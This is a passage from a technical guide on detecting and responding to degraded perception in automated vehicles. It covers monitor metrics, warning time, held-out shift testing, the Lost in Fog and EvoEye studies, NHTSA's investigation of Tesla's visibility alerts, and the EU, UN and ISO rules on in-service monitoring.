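Suppose monitor A gives half of the degraded frames a higher score than any good frame and cannot distinguish the other half from good frames. Its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Monitor B gives the degraded frames the same distribution of scores as the upper half of the good frames. Each degraded frame scores higher than all the good frames in the lower half and, on average, half of those in the upper half, so the AUROC is again 0.75. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, monitor A detects 50% of the degraded frames and monitor B detects 0.2%.

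A team should therefore choose the highest false alarm rate it can accept and compare monitors by their detection rates at that level. AUROC is still useful for rejecting designs early, since a monitor that scores close to 0.5 will not work at any threshold.

### Warning time

An alarm helps only if it leaves time to respond. For example, glare might blind a car's cameras as it approaches a stopped vehicle at 100 km/h. A driver who needs 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² travels 56 m before braking and 64 m while braking. At 100 km/h, the car would cover those 120 m in 4.3 seconds, so the alarm must come at least that long before the car would hit the stopped vehicle without braking.

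An evaluator can include this limit in the detection rate by counting late alarms as misses. If a monitor raises an alarm before the collision in 90 of 100 staged episodes, but only 55 of those alarms come at least 4.3 seconds ahead, its useful detection rate is 55%. Automatic braking removes the 2 seconds of driver reaction time, which lowers the limit in this example to 2.3 seconds.

Warning time also limits how much a monitor can smooth its scores. At 10 frames a second, waiting for three flagged frames delays the warning by only 0.2 seconds, but waiting for 20 would delay it by 1.9 seconds.

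### The harm that remains

A higher detection rate does not always make driving safer, because the response to a false alarm can cause harm too. The remaining harm is

crashes from missed or late detections + crashes caused by false alarms

In an invented comparison, a fleet drives for one million hours and meets 1,000 dangerous episodes, one in ten of which leads to a crash if the car does nothing. The car brakes hard at each alarm, and one in 2,000 needless stops causes a rear-end collision.

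| | No monitor | Sensitive monitor | Less sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous episodes caught in time | 0 | 800 | 600 |
| Crashes in the other episodes | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Needless hard stops | 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Crashes from needless stops | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| All crashes | 100 | 70 | 45 |

The less sensitive monitor prevents more crashes overall. The result would change if the car only slowed gently, since fewer false alarms would then cause a collision. A team therefore has to test the monitor together with the response it triggers.

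If the car only warns its driver, false alarms also do harm because drivers learn to ignore warnings. Suppose drivers respond to 50% of the sensitive monitor's warnings and 90% of the other monitor's. They would then respond in 400 dangerous episodes with the first monitor and 540 with the second. Real response rates have to come from tests with drivers.

### Shifts that the monitor has never met

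Tests on familiar conditions make a monitor look better than it is. Some of the learned monitors described earlier did much worse on a new dataset. A team can look for such losses before release by leaving out one kind of shift at a time:

1. List the shifts in the inventory, such as fog, low sun, dirt and a new camera.
2. Leave one out, then train the monitor and set its threshold on the others.
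3. Measure the detection rate, false alarm rate and warning time on the shift left out, without touching the threshold.
4. Repeat this for each shift and report the worst result along with the average.

The fixed threshold matters because AUROC can hide a failure. Suppose the scores of good frames follow a normal distribution, and a new camera raises every score by one standard deviation. The order of the scores stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. But a threshold that gave 1% false alarms with the old camera now gives 9%.

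Training on light fog and holding out only dense fog is a weak test of the monitor, since the two look alike. A stronger test holds out all fog images, preferably along with all other images from the same places and cameras. The test should also include changes that don't harm the detector, such as dusk if the detector handles it well. Otherwise, a monitor that flags every unusual image would pass.

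If engineers adjust the monitor after seeing its result on a held-out shift, that shift has become part of the monitor's development. The team should therefore hold back at least one shift until the final test, ideally one chosen by people who did not build the monitor. Even this test cannot show how the monitor will handle a change that nobody has thought of.

The team can test a fleet monitor that uses labels by replaying old audit data with a degradation inserted on a known date. Deleting 3.2% of the correct detections at random lowers recall from 0.95 to 0.92. In a harder version, the team deletes 35% of the correct detections at night, which lowers night recall from 0.86 to 0.56 and overall recall by the same 0.03. The team can then measure how long the monitor takes to detect the degradation, and use the unaltered data to measure how often it raises false alarms. A monitor that uses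 only images needs a different test, because deleting detections doesn't change the images.

These tests take a long time because the events they measure are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 100 hours takes about 300 hours without a false alarm. Showing with the same confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of glare episodes takes 29 independent episodes without a miss, or 46 with one miss. Twenty passes along the same road in the same low sun count as closer to one independent episode than to 20.

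### *Lost in Fog* and the clean copy

A monitor can score very well in a published test because the test gave it information it would not have on the road. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) studied Alpamayo R1, a driving model that plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds and explains it in a sentence, for example that the car is slowing because the vehicle ahead is braking. They ran the model on 1,996 scenes and on eight altered versions of each, with artificial noise, fog or changes in brightness.

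The monitor raised an alarm if the model's explanation for the altered images differed by even one word from its explanation for the clean ones. The test counted a plan as unsafe if it differed from the clean plan by more than 5 m. These are the results for five of the eight alterations:

| Alteration | Unsafe plans | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
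| Mild noise | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 82% | 0.873 |
| Light fog | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 82% | 0.864 |
| Dense fog | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 84% | 0.749 |
| Darkness | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% | 84% | 0.754 |
| Severe noise | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 85% | 0.681 |

A car on the road has no clean copy of a foggy image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and do not claim to have a monitor ready for use. They suggest comparing explanations from one frame to the next, or training a small classifier to predict large deviations, but tested neither.

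Comparing successive frames could produce many more false alarms. The explanation should change when a traffic light turns red, and the monitor would have to distinguish that change from one caused by fog. The model's wording is also partly random. In the test, the researchers reset the random choices before each run so that identical images always gave identical explanations, but a car comparing two different frames would not have this advantage.

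The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how many of the tested plans are unsafe. Under mild noise, 82% of the alarms were correct because almost a fifth of all plans counted as unsafe. If only 0.1% of plans were unsafe and both error rates stayed the same, about 2% of the alarms would be correct, and a monitor running at 10 frames a second would raise nearly 1,500 false alarms an hour. Severe noise gave the highest share of correct alarms, 85%, only because most plans there were unsafe. With the same share of unsafe plans as under mild noise, 35% of the alarms would be correct.

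Exceeding the 5 m limit is also less alarming than it sounds. On average, the clean and altered plans were each only 2.0 to 2.3 m from the car's actual path, yet they differed from each other by about 10 m. These figures are consistent only if the difference combines all 64 points of a plan into one number. A difference of 5 m then corresponds to a typical gap of 5/√64, or about 0.6 m, at each point. Mild noise made the plans only 0.01 m less accurate on average, so many of the "unsafe" ones were probably as good as the clean ones.

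The alterations were artificial and applied to single moments, so the test could not measure warning time. The model also needs 8 to 15 seconds per frame on a data-centre GPU, during which a car at 50 km/h travels at least 110 m. The experiment shows that the model's explanations and plans tend to change together, but it does not give a false alarm rate for a car.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

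The fullest public account of a monitor in service comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar and relying on cameras alone, which removed a cross-check between two kinds of sensor. As part of this change, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is software meant to detect when poor visibility impairs the system and to warn the driver. This on-vehicle monitor is for changes that last seconds or minutes, such as glare, and was not designed to find a slow decline over years.

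In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after cars with FSD engaged entered areas with sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of these crashes, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the evaluation's closing summary, reports that in the crashes reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before the crash. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the monitor again gave a late warning or none, while FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

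The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This is a weak claim, since an earlier alert may affect a crash without preventing it. The other six crashes suggest that the update would have left much of the problem in place. If engineers used recordings of any of these crashes to develop the update, the nine crashes are not an independent test of it.

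The same day NHTSA closed the evaluation, it opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more recent incidents. NHTSA says its concern applies to both the original monitor and the updated version, but it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

### What nine crashes can and cannot show

Nine crashes show that the monitor can fail in common conditions, but they cannot give its detection rate. If an alert comes in time and the driver avoids a crash, there is no crash report. Suppose one in 100 dangerous episodes without a timely alert ends in a crash. Nine crashes would then result whether the monitor caught 91% of 10,000 episodes or only 10% of 1,000, since it would miss 900 either way.

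The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes involving FSD. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting during parts of the period.

Other records raise similar doubts about Tesla's crash data. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) is part of a separate audit of numerous Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. In preliminary contact with NHTSA, Tesla indicated that a data collection problem had caused the delays and said it had fixed the problem (NHTSA, 2025). According to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that sends the data, so Tesla receives no automatic report. The people who test a monitor may therefore be least likely to learn of its worst failures. A manufacturer can reduce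 this risk by also searching police reports, insurance claims and repair records.

### A regulator's questions as a test specification

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, sent on 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for a series of time intervals for each visibility condition and severity at which its system hands control back to the driver. For each crash, NHTSA also asked for the time between the last visibility alert and the crash. Any team testing an on-vehicle monitor could measure the same intervals on a test track. The values below are invented, for a car driving at 100 km/h in glare towards a stopped vehicle that it would reach after 6 seconds.

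| Interval | Invented result |
|---|---|
| From the first view of the glare to its recognition | 1.5 s |
| From recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | 0.3 s |
| From recognition to the alert | 0.5 s |
| From the alert to disengagement | 3.0 s |
| From the last alert to the crash | 4.0 s |

The monitor detects the glare, so a test that only counted detections would record a success. But the alert comes 4.0 seconds before the collision, and the driver in the earlier example needs 4.3. Braking at the same rate, the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 37 km/h. Detecting the glare half a second sooner would let the driver stop in time. Engineers can use the separate intervals to see where they could gain that half second.

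NHTSA also asks for details that help to interpret the intervals, including the conditions the system cannot recognise and the greatest distance at which it detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. For two versions of the monitor (Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker), Tesla must state how many training and test examples contain fog, glare or dust. It must also give the threshold and the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. These numbers would let NHTSA calculate the detection rate, which it cannot get from the nine crashes, as long as Tesla did not test on the same examples it used for training.

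NHTSA also asks about every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. It asks what drawbacks came with each change, such as a lower detection rate. A team should record this trade-off between missed hazards and needless stops each time it changes a threshold.

In the letter, NHTSA also treats the alert as part of the system. It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and how Tesla tested the effect on drivers. Such a change doesn't affect the monitor's detection rate but can make the monitor less useful. If drivers took 3 seconds instead of 2 to react to a silent alert, the warning time needed in the example would rise from 4.3 to 5.3 seconds.

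The letter contains no pass criteria because NHTSA wrote it to gather evidence. A manufacturer that uses it as a test specification has to add its own limit for each interval, the number of test runs, and the required pass rate.

### Tesla's position

In a website footnote that NHTSA cites in the letter, Tesla states that drivers must actively supervise FSD and that it does not make the car autonomous. On this view, a driver who watches the road can notice fog or glare without an alert. But NHTSA also cites other public statements and asks whether they overstate what FSD can do. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight.

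Tesla also said during an earnings call in April 2025 that a breakthrough it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The name suggests that the network receives raw values from the image sensor instead of a processed picture. This could preserve contrast that image processing would remove, but it could not recover detail from saturated pixels or light that fog or dust blocked before it reached the lens.

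Outsiders cannot check the claim because the evidence for it is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asks NHTSA to withhold a presentation on photon counting, including data from low-visibility situations, saying that publication would help competitors, which is a common commercial reason. NHTSA has requested the test results and asked which cars and software versions use the method and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

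Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* notes that the document's contents are not public, so its title alone does not show that Tesla regretted removing radar.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extends the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on photon counting, the crashes, the design of the alerts and false detections. In November Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) quotes Tesla's claim that the new version handles speed more naturally in bad weather. That claim is about how the car drives, not whether it detects that its cameras are impaired.

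According to Just Auto, NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the case as still at this stage. A search in early December found no public copy of Tesla's answers and no recall resulting from the investigation.

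## Responding to a confirmed loss, and what standards and regulators require

Once the team has confirmed that recall has fallen from 0.95 to 0.92, it first has to reduce the risk with the detector it has, because retraining and approval can take months and the cars keep driving in the meantime. It then has to find the cause before choosing a remedy. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that the literature often overlooks the problems practitioners face.

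### In the car: slow down, warn or stop

The mildest response is to drive more slowly. A car should be able to stop within the distance *d* at which its detector reliably finds a pedestrian. With a reaction time *t* and braking at *a*, the highest suitable speed *v* follows from

v × t + v² / (2a) = d

If a vehicle reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², it can travel at up to 101 km/h and still stop within a detection distance of 80 m. If fog halves that distance to 40 m, the maximum speed drops to 69 km/h, and at 20 m it is 46 km/h. Reducing speed helps when the detector finds people later than before. If it misses people in dark clothes at every distance, driving slowly only makes a collision less severe.

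If there is a driver, the car should warn them and start slowing down at the same moment, because the driver needs time to look up and react. A car without a driver has to stop by itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, calls this a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car brakes to a standstill in the safest possible place, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. At that rate, stopping takes 24 m and 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h, and 96 m and 6.9 seconds from 100 km/h.

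The car still has to detect obstacles during those seconds, so the manoeuvre should not depend on the detector that has just failed. A simpler fallback, such as the grouping of lidar points described earlier, can take over. Under the EU regulation, the car may move off again only after a self-check or a human operator confirms that the cause has gone. A self-check can confirm that a lens is clean, but it can't use the failed detector to confirm that the detector now finds everyone.

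### Across the fleet: withdrawing conditions from the ODD

Suppose again that the whole loss comes from night recall falling to 0.56. A fleet that passes 100,000 pedestrians a day, 10% of them at night, would miss 3,000 more a day. Removing night driving from the ODD would prevent all the extra misses and give up a tenth of the encounters. If the 3,000 misses were spread evenly over all conditions, giving up a tenth of the encounters would prevent only 300 of them. The team would then have to lower speeds everywhere or suspend the service.

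The car must be able to recognise the conditions it is supposed to avoid. The EU regulation lists precipitation, time of day, light intensity, fog, road markings, road category and geographical area. A car cannot check for "pedestrians in dark clothes on fresh asphalt" before it encounters them, so the team has to use the map to exclude repaved streets from the area where the car may drive.

A badly planned restriction can create a new danger. A fully automated car must stop when it reaches the boundary of its ODD, so if the team removes rain from the ODD, a sudden shower could stop hundreds of cars in traffic. The regulation also requires the system to anticipate such exits. A robotaxi fleet must therefore refuse trips that might not end before the rain arrives. Privately owned cars may receive the restriction as a software update, and the team has to track how many cars have not yet installed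 it.

While the cause is unknown, the team should withdraw too many operating conditions rather than too few, and restore each one once it passes a new audit. Once night driving is withdrawn, overall recall rises to 0.96, which is higher than at release. The team should not mistake this for a repair, because the detector is still as poor at night as before. The fleet also stops supplying night recordings from automated driving, so to test a repair the team needs test vehicles with safety drivers, or customers' cars that run the detector silently while a person drives.

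### Telling a sensor fault from a changed world

A fall in recall to 0.92 can come from a small loss in every car or a large loss in a few. For example, if 94% of pedestrians meet cars with a recall of 0.95 and 6% meet cars with a recall of 0.45, the overall recall is 0.92. Cleaning or repairing the few cars fixes the second kind of loss. Retraining would not, because a network cannot detect a pedestrian if no light from that person reached the image sensor.

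The team can separate the causes in this order:

1. Rerun the release test set on the software and computers now in the cars. If recall on it is no longer 0.95, someone has installed the wrong network, or the computer no longer runs it correctly. If recall is still 0.95, the cause lies in the sensors, the world or the mix of conditions.
2. Compute recall within each slice, to rule out a mere change in the mix of conditions.
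3. Compare cars. Among 50 labelled pedestrians, a car with a recall of 0.92 misses 4 on average, and one with a recall of 0.45 misses 27 or 28. Only about one in 200 cars with a recall of 0.92 would miss 10 or more by chance.
4. Compare cameras within the suspect cars, since dirt or damage usually affects only one.
5. Compare places and dates. If every car does worse on the same streets from the same week, the streets have probably changed.

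Labelling 50 pedestrians for each of 1,000 cars would take 50,000 labels. Instead, the team can first rank the cars by a measure that needs no labels, such as image sharpness or disagreement with the lidar, then label pedestrians only for the worst cars and a random sample of the rest.

A loss that appears in hundreds of cars at once can still come from their cameras. If a supplier delivered a batch of lenses that all cloud over in their third year, the loss follows the age or part number of the camera, whatever streets the cars drive on. If the oldest cars all serve one city, worn lenses look like a change in that city. The team can check whether newer cars do equally badly there, or move a few old cars elsewhere and see whether they still do badly.

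A repair trial gives stronger evidence than any of these comparisons. The team randomly selects half of the suspect cars, cleans, recalibrates or replaces their cameras, and then sends all the suspect cars along the same route. If performance recovers only in the treated cars, the cameras caused the loss and the repair corrects it.

### Retraining without losing old conditions

If the world has changed, the team needs new training data. It can use the clips that revealed the loss, but it also needs some of them to test the repair, so it should divide them by drive before training starts. Clips collected by triggers are suitable for training but not for measuring recall afterwards.

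New clips have little influence if the old training set is large. A thousand clips added to a million make up 0.1% of the data, and the network may still make errors on them after training. If the training software draws each new clip 100 times as often as an old one, their share rises to 9%, but the network may then memorise those thousand scenes, so adding more varied clips helps more than repeating the same ones.

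Training on the new clips alone is quicker, but the loss function then doesn't penalize errors in the old conditions. The table shows invented results for the fleet with 100,000 pedestrians a day.

| Detector | Recall by day | Recall at night | Overall recall | Misses per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.950 | 5,000 |
| Degraded at night | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.920 | 8,000 |
| Retrained on night clips only | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.934 | 6,600 |
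| Retrained on old and new clips | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.948 | 5,200 |

Training on night clips alone gives the best night recall and raises the overall figure, yet the detector now misses 1,800 more people a day in daylight. The team therefore has to compare the old and new detectors in every slice. On the same labelled images, it can calculate the change in recall from the disagreements, as in a silent test run. The uncertainty of that change also depends only on the disagreements:

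standard error ≈ √(found only by new + found only by old) / all pedestrians

Suppose that among 5,000 daytime pedestrians the new detector alone finds 45 and the old one alone finds 60. The detection rate changes by −0.003 with a standard error of 0.002, so the lower 95% limit is about −0.006. If the team accepts a loss of at most 0.01 in any slice, the new detector passes. With 500 pedestrians and counts of 4 and 6, the change is −0.004 but the lower limit is −0.014, so the detector fails because the sample is too small to rule out a loss above 0.01. Correlation between pedestrians in the same clip widens these limits further.

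Testing more slices makes the whole test harder to pass. If an acceptable detector has a 95% chance of passing each of 50 independent tests, it has only an 8% chance of passing them all. To have a 95% chance of passing all 50, it needs a 99.9% chance of passing each one. The team should collect enough pedestrians per slice to reach that level, because dropping a slice after it fails would defeat the purpose of the test.

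A new detector's features, confidences and miss rates differ from those of the old one, so the team also has to recalculate every monitoring quantity that depends on them, including the Mahalanobis means, activation ranges, confidence thresholds and CUSUM scores. The earlier language-model example showed how an error guarantee can fail when a team skips this step.

Resetting the reference with each release can hide a gradual decline. Suppose the rule allows each release's recall to be up to 0.02 lower than the previous release's. Five releases in a row that each lose 0.015 would all pass, yet recall would fall from 0.95 to 0.875. The team should therefore keep the original test set and the minimum from the original safety case alongside the new reference.

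### Adapting the network inside the car

Retraining takes months, which is too slow for changes like fog that arrive in minutes. The network can instead adjust itself on the road, without labels. The simplest method changes only its normalisation. Many networks subtract a mean from each internal feature and divide by a standard deviation, and both values come from training. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and a pedestrian gives a value of 18, which is normalised to (18 − 10)/4 = 2. In fog the contrast halves, the mean drops to 8, the standard deviation to 2 and the pedestrian's value to 12. With the old statistics, the normalised value is only 0.5. With statistics from the last few minutes, it is 2 again, so the pedestrian stands out as clearly as before.

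This can quickly restore some performance when a change affects the whole image evenly. It can also do harm, because statistics collected over an hour on an empty motorway may be wrong for the first busy street.

Methods that change the weights can fail more badly. One approach adjusts the weights to reduce the entropy of the outputs. Recognising objects better reduces entropy, but so does confidently classifying every doubtful shape as background. Another approach trains the network on its own detections. Any pedestrian it misses then counts as background, which trains it to ignore similar people. If this lowers recall by 0.0001 a day, recall takes 300 days to fall by 0.03, and each day's change is too small to look unusual.

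Such drift is hard to notice because adaptation also makes the monitor less reliable. Lower entropy means higher confidence, so a confidence-based estimate of accuracy rises even if the network has got worse. Also, 1,000 cars that adapt separately end up with 1,000 different detectors. An audit then measures their average performance, so it can miss a car that has adapted badly.

A manufacturer that wants the benefit of adapting a network's weights on the road can limit the damage. It can allow changes only to the normalisation values, within fixed limits, and restore the release values at the start of each drive. It can also run a frozen copy alongside the adapted network to detect when the two disagree. While parked, the car can test the adapted network on stored, labelled images, which takes half a minute for 1,000 images at 30 ms each. This test shows whether the network has got worse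 in conditions it used to handle, but not whether it has improved in the new ones. The case for adapting weights on public roads therefore looks weak unless someone labels recordings from the adapted cars.

### EvoEye: updating the monitor from its own errors

The monitor may need updating as well as the detector. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested a way to choose the data for updating a monitor that predicts whether a car will collide within the next 3 seconds. Its inputs are messages inside the driving software about detected objects, their predicted paths, the car's plan and its control commands. The monitor has about 25,000 parameters and takes 2.5 ms per prediction on an ordinary processor.

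The update runs in the CARLA simulator with Baidu's Apollo software:

1. Train a first monitor on simulated drives.
2. For each drive, calculate the average gap between the predicted risk and what actually happened (1 for a frame that precedes a collision, 0 for any other).
3. Create new drives, mostly near those where this error is large or varies a lot between similar drives.
4. After every 20 new drives, retrain the monitor and recalculate all the errors.

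The researchers ran this loop for six hours in each of two settings, a motorway where other cars cut in and an intersection without traffic lights for turning cars. For comparison, they ran randomly chosen drives for the same amount of time. The table shows the share of frames before a collision that each monitor flagged, with the threshold set to target a 5% false alarm rate.

| Monitor | Motorway | Intersection | Missed frames recovered, motorway | Missed frames recovered, intersection |
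|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 48.9% | 64.8% | | |
| Updated with random drives | 42.6% | 69.5% | 13.5% | 38.8% |
| Updated with chosen drives | 56.4% | 75.0% | 31.2% | 47.9% |

Choosing the drives helped, while random extra data made the motorway monitor worse. But the figures for recovered frames leave out frames that the monitor caught before the update and missed afterwards. If those figures cover the whole test set, recovering 31.2% of the missed motorway frames should have raised the detection rate from 48.9% to 64.8%. It reached only 56.4%, so the updated monitor must have stopped flagging about a sixth of the frames it used to catch. The same calculation gives about a tenth at the intersection. A team that updates a monitor therefore needs the same slice-by-slice comparison as for a detector.

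The monitor also warns too often. Before the update, it flagged all 25 motorway drives that ended in a collision, with a median warning time of 4.2 seconds, but its published precision implies that it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 drives without a collision. The updated version's false alarm rate on the motorway works out at roughly 7% per frame, or almost 5,000 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second.

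Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their two simulated scenarios may not represent other conditions. Their monitor predicts collisions and does not detect a decline in perception. The loop also depends on a simulator that records the outcome of every drive. On the road, there is no such record when the network misses a pedestrian who comes to no harm, so a fleet operator would have to use labelled audits to find the monitor's errors.

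### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

A detector that works as designed but misses too many people falls under ISO 21448. According to Abrecht and colleagues' summary of the standard, clause 11 requires the manufacturer to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 then requires field monitoring to check the manufacturer's risk estimate and identify new risks as the surroundings change. The manufacturer must therefore look for the consequences of distribution shift even if no crash has happened. The summary describes a required process but gives no minimum recall or maximum detection delay.

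ISO/PAS 8800 concerns the safety of AI in road vehicles. In 2024, Abrecht and colleagues described it as an upcoming standard that drew on the idea of safety concerns. That description does not establish that the standard requires any particular monitoring, so an assessor should ask the manufacturer which of its clauses the safety case relies on. The standard is not a law, but approval authorities and courts may use such standards to judge whether a manufacturer took reasonable care.

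### The EU regulation

Regulation 2022/1426 comes closest to a legal duty to detect degraded perception. It applies to fully automated vehicles in defined areas, on fixed routes and in parking facilities, so it does not cover driver assistance. Three of its requirements bear on the question:

- The system must recognise when a condition of its ODD no longer holds.
- It must diagnose its own faults and evaluate its ability to perform the entire driving task, which includes detecting objects.
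- The manufacturer must have processes to keep the system safe over its lifetime, taking account of wear "especially for sensors" and new traffic scenarios.

A muddy lens falls under the second requirement, but it is less clear whether a decline from 0.95 to 0.92 does. The regulation defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and treats missed detections separately, as a weakness of the intended function. A manufacturer could argue that the car need not diagnose such a weakness itself. The third requirement covers the slow decline more clearly, but it does not specify a method, and the manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria.

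The data that the car must record would not reveal the decline either. The recorded events include emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, system failures and minimal risk manoeuvres, each with the time, position and software version. If the car narrowly passes a pedestrian it never detected, none of these events is triggered. For periodic roadworthiness tests, the regulation requires that an inspector can check the system's status from its failure warning signal. A car whose detector had degraded without triggering that signal would pass the check.

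*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) extended the rules for automated parking at up to 30 km/h. The approval scheme had previously allowed at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year in the EU, and the amendment is a step towards allowing unlimited numbers of self-parking cars. The cars' operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. This would cover the planned repainting of a car park, but not unplanned changes such as a lamp failing overnight.

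### The UN rules of 2026

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving at its session of 22–26 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026; GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The UN Regulation is number 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and a UN official expects it to enter into force in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Countries that belong to a 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals under the regulation.

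The United States, Canada and China are not party to that agreement. There is a parallel Global Technical Regulation for them, but it is not binding in a country until that country makes its own rules (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

Both texts place much of their emphasis on what happens after approval. In the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group states that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case, and in-service monitoring and reporting than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft does not prescribe a single performance metric. An authority can therefore ask how a manufacturer would notice a fall in recall, but these accounts mention no number for judging the answer.

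Interpreting the Global Technical Regulation in practice depends partly on a guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes as a draft that was due to go before the responsible working party in September.

A different UN regulation covers driver assistance. Its text on EUR-Lex states that a system might not recognise certain environmental conditions and that the driver is expected to be in control at all times. The system in the Tesla investigation described earlier also relies on the driver to stay in control, although it falls under US rules.

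### NHTSA's crash-reporting order

In the United States, NHTSA requires reports of incidents involving automated driving systems or Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a driver supervises. In March 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) announced a request to extend this information collection with changes. NHTSA later asked the Office of Management and Budget to reinstate it for three years, with simpler reports that focus on safety-critical information. The request to "reinstate" it suggests that the earlier approval had lapsed in the meantime.

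This is a duty to report events, so a manufacturer can comply in full without measuring recall. A fall of 0.03 in recall appears in the reports only if it contributes to crashes, and even then a few extra crashes would be hard to distinguish from chance.

| Rule | Duty to look for degraded perception | Duty to report or record events |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, clause 13 | Yes, through field monitoring; no performance figure in the summary | Not its main purpose |
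| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Partly: ODD limits, faults, ability to drive and sensor wear | Yes |
| UN Regulation 185 and the Global Technical Regulation | In-service monitoring; the accounts cited here give no figure for perception | Yes |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | No | Yes |

### A checklist for the assessor

None of these sources sets a minimum recall, so an assessor has to judge the manufacturer's own limits and the evidence that it keeps to them. The right-hand column lists answers that should prompt further questions.

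| Evidence to ask for | Reason for concern |
|---|---|
| Minimum recall and tolerance for each slice, with the date of approval | Someone set or changed the limit after seeing the result |
| Reference set with its labelling guide, camera type and software version | Nobody can reproduce the release figure of 0.95 |
| Latest audit, with sampling method, number of clips and confidence intervals | All clips come from triggers, or only the overall figure exists |
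| Back-test and the review date derived from it | The date follows the release calendar instead of measured losses |
| Monitor tests on a shift held out of its development, including warning times | The manufacturer reports only AUROC |
| Log of alarms, investigations and threshold changes | Alarms became rarer after someone raised the threshold |
| Track tests of the fallback with a covered or blinded sensor | The fallback uses the output of the impaired network |
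| Dates of each confirmed loss and ODD restriction, and the share of cars reached | The manufacturer lifted a restriction without new data from those conditions |
| Breakdown of the misses by car, camera, version, place and date | The team retrained before checking the sensors |
| Comparison of old and new detectors in every slice | Overall recall rose, but some slices are missing from the report |
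| New monitor thresholds for each release, and the original minimum | Each release has to match only the one before it |
| Limits on adaptation inside the car, with results on stored test images | The manufacturer cannot reconstruct which weights a car was using |
| Incidents from police, insurance and repair records, compared with those reported | The manufacturer knows only of crashes that the cars reported themselves |
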